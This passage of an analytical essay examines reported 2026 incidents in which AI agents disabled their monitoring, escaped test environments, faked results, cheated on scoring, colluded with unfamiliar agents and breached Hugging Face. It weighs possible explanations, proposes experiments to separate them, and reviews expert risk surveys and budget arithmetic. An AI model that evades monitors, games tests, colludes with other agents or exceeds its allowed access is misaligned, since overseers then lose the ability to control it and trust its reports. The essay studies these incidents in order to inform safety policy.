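OpenAI had seen several more cases in which an agent started new work with monitoring turned off. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid being monitored.

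METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from different major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many times agents behaved properly, but they show that the evidence is more than one anecdote repeated by a few researchers.

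### Which explanation fits best?

Each explanation makes different predictions, and the 2026 cases give some support to all of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early power-seeking | Agents gather access and avoid oversight even when no score depends on it | 66 of 100 agents wanted credentials or systems for general use, and agents disabled monitoring in routine work | A leading agent lost interest in Hugging Face when it found nothing useful for the test |
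| Test-cheating | Misbehaviour is most common where honest work can't earn a high score, and increases if training rewards it | Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those on the message board, and cheating increased during training | Some agents sacrificed their own scores, and the October cases involved no test |
| Poor security | Misbehaviour becomes rare when developers use their normal safeguards | OpenAI's monitors were off during the July tests, and it had missed earlier warnings | Agents got past barriers that OpenAI had tested, and disabled monitoring that was in place in October |

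Cheating on tests best explains what happened in July. OpenAI traced the research model's history and found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of its training runs. Training then reinforced them. The agents' stated reasons, their choice of targets and their focus on impossible tasks all fit this history. It would be odd for agents that wanted as much access as possible to spend so much effort on a scorer.

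However, this explanation is more compatible with the argument for early power-seeking than it seems, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a system to seek power for its own sake. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and they sought credentials, computers and allies because these would help. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, on a small scale. Thorstad's distinction between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to disempower humanity still applies, since nothing in the record suggests that the agents sought more than the test seemed to require. The worry is about an agent whose goal requires more power or never counts as finished.

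The self-sacrifice needs a further explanation, because an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't give it up. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training agents to work together on shared tasks. If so, the agents learned to cooperate with other agents in general, including unfamiliar ones that were doing something forbidden. This would be goal misgeneralisation, and it is worrying because a safety plan that uses some AI agents to watch others depends on the watchers not joining in.

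Poor security helps explain why the July attack succeeded. OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for customers to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July didn't understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

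But poor security explains only how the agents could get out, not why they tried. The agents also used flaws that nobody had known about, so OpenAI couldn't have fixed them in advance. It could still have given the agents less access and watched them more closely, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a controllable technology fits the July incident fairly well. The October incident is harder to reconcile with their view, because the control that failed was the monitoring itself, which agents disabled while doing ordinary work.

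The strongest reassuring evidence is a comparison OpenAI made after the incident. It built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that running the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is close to the controlled experiment that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and it suggests that much of the behaviour depends on the setting.

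OpenAI's summary doesn't give the rates themselves, though, and a hundredfold fall from 50% would still leave one run in 200. The company also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they may do less well against something new.

Low rates offer less protection when agents can influence one another. If a developer started 20,000 agents and each had a 0.4% chance of misbehaving on its own, about 80 would do so. In July, one agent's message started the main board, and most of the agents on it when the attack began went along with the attack. Tests that examine one agent at a time would miss this influence almost entirely.

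### Observations that would separate the explanations

OpenAI wants to know whether the October agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or had "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". It plans to run paired tests, restart agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity. A useful pair would give an agent the same job twice, with a safety monitor in its way in one test and an ordinary program, such as one that records how long tasks take, in the other. Carelessness would be the likelier explanation if agents removed both equally often, but the case for early power-seeking would look considerably stronger if they removed the monitor much more often.

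A similar experiment could test the explanation for what happened in July. Researchers could give agents impossible tasks and tell some of them that the scorer checks only the final answer. Agents that were merely cheating should submit the answer and stop. If agents kept collecting credentials after securing full marks, seeking a high score wouldn't explain their behaviour. Researchers could also let agents earn credit for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI has started to reward such reports in training, which should make break-outs much rarer if test-cheating is the main cause.

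The test of the poor-security explanation, as of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, is whether agents keep escaping from competent operators. Several years of heavy use without a serious escape would support the explanation, while repeated escapes at several companies would be strong evidence against it.

Most of these observations would be more convincing if the agents didn't suspect they were being tested. Researchers can partly deal with this by copying real working conditions closely, or by suppressing the internal activity associated with test awareness and checking whether the good behaviour remains. If the good behaviour disappears, the low rates in system cards will deserve much less trust.

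Outsiders would also need more access than they had in August. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not do either with the model behind most of the July attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

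## How to set priorities when experts disagree about the odds

Experiments that could tell early power-seeking from test-cheating may take years, but governments set budgets annually. An official deciding how much to spend on preventing a loss of control will want to know how likely one is, and experts give wildly different answers. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is slang for this probability.)

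### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, an American research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Some were asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, giving a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some gave very large figures.

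AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

That doubling from 5% to 10% is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10% may simply be the next one up from 5%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if a few more of them had answered 5%. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026.

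The wording of a survey question can change forecasts a great deal. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, although an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in earlier results. If a group's answers to such similar questions differ by half a century, its answer about extinction is probably imprecise too.

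We also can't infer what researchers want done from the odds they give. In the later survey, 72% supported more safety research, but 34% were most optimistic about faster AI development over the next five years and 34% about slower development. More were seriously concerned about fake information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

### Whose views the samples leave out

The later survey covered people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and nine in ten of those invited didn't reply. AI Impacts thinks it probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, which publish less in these venues than they used to. Such samples also include few women. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of authors at two of the same conferences, 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men, so most of the imbalance was already present in the field.

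None of these samples selects people because they have to live with AI. A nurse who uses a translation tool in Tigrinya may know better than a machine-learning researcher how a hospital copes when its software fails, though she has no special knowledge of whether a future system will seek power. Her experience is relevant because estimates of the odds of a catastrophe depend partly on how well institutions would cope.

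A panel can also sound more alarmed than it is because of how its organisers define catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 international experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the world could recover from either. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

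People who choose to attend an event about extinction are also a poor sample. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the researchers in the survey published in 2024. The models' answers add very little evidence, since their training data probably included published estimates of the risk.

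### Why specialists disagree

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, again about 10%. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

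The averages below run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

In Field's sample, the professions differed only slightly about AI's drives and much more about whether people could switch it off. That suggests the main dispute is over whether people could stay in control, as it is between Carlsmith and "AI as Normal Technology". But the sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field belonged to.

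Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety, and that the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. He concludes that researchers should explain AI safety ideas better. That might help, but people who find the worry silly are also unlikely to read about it, so their ignorance may result from their opinion.

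### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament comparing specialists with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After months of debate, the two groups were almost as far apart as when they started.

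Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that nearly always had answers within a few years, and they have done badly on AI. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This is a reason to treat their 0.38% as probably too low, but we can't infer by how much, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that people will control it.

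Even careful organisations can misreport such figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been close to a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it. A member who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

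### The warnings of September 2026

The figures that attracted most attention in 2026 came from individuals. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. According to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger said the estimate was his personal view, the risk from today's models was low, and researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

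Other insiders attached different conditions to their estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the figure at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Averaging these numbers would make no sense, because their conditions and time frames differ. Nanda and Irving were speaking in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that admits its sample isn't representative.

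Insiders deserve a hearing because they see systems before the public does. But they can't learn from a model's behaviour in training how governments, armies or rival companies would respond to a crisis.

In November the magazine *WIRED* asked specialists from several fields what worried them about AI. Most thought safeguards were falling behind, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary, but they feared different things:

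- Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned against using AI models to run nuclear systems, and said people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence.
- Steph Guerra of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, was concerned about help with making dangerous pathogens.
- Kapoor expected attackers to have a temporary advantage over defenders in cybersecurity.
- Bengio wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and also worried about the concentration of power.
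- Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project was worried about workers.

A government could act on any of these concerns without first agreeing on the odds of extinction.

### The case against doom probabilities

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the share of houses that burned in previous years. This frequency is called a base rate, and there isn't one for superintelligence because nobody has built it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that people are used to probabilities that come from a tested method and so give estimates of AI existential risk more credit than they deserve. They say that if someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for the evidence before doing anything.

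Critics also complain that the path to disaster is unclear. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted taking part in the survey published in 2024 because its questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation wouldn't by itself kill everyone, so anyone who predicts extinction must also explain how the last survivors would die. This is a good objection to Hubinger's figure, which is about killing all humans. It matters less for permanent disempowerment, which could happen with billions of people still alive.

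Breakthrough Journal, an American magazine on technology and the environment, made a similar case in November 2026. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. They have spent years studying environmental predictions of doom, and they distrust calculations that make the odds of catastrophe look precise. An expert who says 10% may have no particular reason to prefer that to 3% or 30%.

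Two of the article's other claims are weaker. It calls misalignment "incoherent" because people use the word both when a model follows instructions to make a bioweapon and when it hacks a website against instructions. But both go against the developer's intentions. The article also says every prominent incident involved models in tests designed to push their limits, but the OpenAI agents that disabled their monitoring in October were doing routine work.

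Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting smaller disasters, which people would survive and could check against the forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, starting with those that cause a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If the forecasts of smaller harms prove accurate, they may give us some information about the larger ones. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, since he and Kapoor object only to putting numbers on extinction.

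### What a budget assumes

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a government can't avoid using a probability, because its budget implies one. Suppose a country of 50 million people will spend up to $1 million to prevent one death, and a $100 million programme would reduce the danger from misaligned AI by a hundredth. The programme is worth buying if it prevents at least 100 expected deaths, which it does if the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone in the country is 0.02% or more. A finance minister who rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the chance were lower, even if she says the odds are unknowable.

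She may, however, doubt that the programme would work at all. In that case we can't infer from her decision what odds she has in mind, because the decision depends on both the size of the danger and the effect of the programme. And while the reply shows that declining to give a number isn't neutral, it doesn't make anyone's number reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and this arithmetic doesn't address that objection. The objection is strong against banning open models based on a guess, but much weaker against a research grant or a duty to report escaped agents, which impose little burden and which a later government can cancel. So a government should need more evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to reverse.

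### Expected deaths: an illustration

The probabilities here are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that misaligned AI will kill all 8.2 billion people within the next twenty years. The expected loss is 82 million lives, or 4.1 million a year. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. The table compares that toll with the expected annual deaths from misaligned AI at three different probabilities.

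| Chance over twenty years | Expected deaths | Per year | Compared with malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 4.1 million | nearly seven times as many |
| 0.15% | 12.3 million | 615,000 | about the same |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 41,000 | about one fifteenth |

The estimates of the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament fall on different sides of the middle row, so which problem is larger depends on whose estimate we use. If we spread their estimates evenly over the years to 2100, which is a crude assumption, the specialists' 3% comes to about 3.2 million expected deaths a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 400,000.

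Expected deaths are also odd to compare with real ones. Malaria will almost certainly kill hundreds of thousands of people next year, whereas misaligned AI will most likely kill nobody in that way, even if the 1% estimate is correct.

### Harm averted per dollar

Even if everyone put the risk from misaligned AI at 1%, a government deciding where to spend its money would still need to know how much harm the next dollar would prevent. It should spend nothing on a huge problem that money can't reduce, but may be right to spend a lot on a smaller one with a cheap remedy.

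In randomised trials, insecticide-treated bed nets reduced deaths among young children by about a sixth, and charity evaluators estimate that saving a life with them costs several thousand dollars. At a round figure of $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save about 200,000 lives, if enough people still needed nets.

For $1 billion of alignment research to do as well, it would have to prevent 200,000 expected deaths. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the research needs to remove only about 0.25% of the risk, lowering the chance from 1% to roughly 0.998%. If the chance is 0.01%, it needs to remove nearly a quarter of the risk, which would be hard for any research programme.

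Nobody knows how much of the danger $1 billion would remove. The training by OpenAI and Apollo Research cut covert behaviour thirtyfold in tests, but nobody knows how much that changes the odds of losing control. Some spending could even increase the danger. Fear of AI helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and better alignment could encourage companies to release more powerful systems sooner.

This uncertainty is a reason to first fund work that would reduce it. Tracking the asteroid YR4 was useful mainly because it showed astronomers whether anyone needed to do more. Experiments on why agents disable their monitors could help in the same way, even if they don't make any system safer by themselves. But their results have to be able to change a decision, and a government should ask which result would make it spend less.

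### A rich state with laboratories and a poor one without

The same global odds can give different countries different priorities. If misaligned AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next twenty years, the United States, with about 340 million people, would have about 170,000 expected deaths a year, roughly four times the number who die on its roads. Nigeria, with about 235 million people, would have nearly 120,000. But malaria kills more than 180,000 people a year in Nigeria, around 30% of the world's malaria deaths. At these odds, malaria is the larger problem in Nigeria, although it is much smaller than the AI risk worldwide.

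The United States can also do more about the danger. It can order a company in California to admit inspectors or delay a release, and the company would bear much of the cost. American regulators often value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standards a $1 billion programme would be justified if it prevented 100 expected American deaths. Even at the sceptical figure of 0.01%, the programme would need to remove only about 0.3% of the danger to Americans to do this. The same $1 billion would save far more lives if it were spent on bed nets abroad, but safety research rarely competes with malaria programmes for money in Washington.

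A health ministry in Abuja that diverted $1 million from bed nets to its own alignment research would save about 200 fewer lives and have a negligible effect on training runs in California. It would do better to contribute a few people to a regional AI evaluation team and to buy things that would be useful even if misalignment turned out to be harmless, such as paper records and backup power, which hospitals also need during ordinary cyberattacks.

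The country that hosts the AI laboratories also has a duty to reduce the risk, whether or not doing so is cost-effective, because its companies impose that risk on people abroad. We don't usually let a factory poison a river, even if the money for filters would save more lives elsewhere.

### Future generations and tiny probabilities

These figures cover only people alive now. Someone who cares only about those people can therefore regard misalignment as a priority if she thinks the odds are close to 1% and can be reduced. At 0.01%, her case is much weaker. Someone who also counts future people might still put the problem first, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

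Critics of longtermism, such as Torres, object that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers of future people can justify anything. Philosophers call a similar puzzle Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a vast number of lives in return. You don't believe him, but he can always promise a larger number, and if you decide by multiplying the probability by the number of lives, you eventually have to hand over the wallet.

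Counting only people alive today limits the problem, because it caps the stakes at 8.2 billion lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everyone then comes to about eight expected deaths, too few to treat as a global emergency.

Another answer is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible, which is the 0.01% in the example above. But people can get a risk under the limit by dividing it into shorter periods. A 1% chance over twenty years is only about one in 700,000 on any given day, so someone who applied Buffon's rule every day would never act on it. A limit like this makes sense only when applied to the whole period that a decision affects.

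Small probabilities of disaster can also be used to argue for faster AI development. Someone could claim a 0.01% chance that slowing AI would leave humanity without the medicine to stop a deadly pandemic, and multiplying that chance by the stakes would favour going faster. If neither this claim nor the claim of an AI disaster has evidence behind it, the two cancel out. People who argue for caution need some reason to think the disaster they fear is more likely, such as cases in which AI agents have already switched off their monitors.
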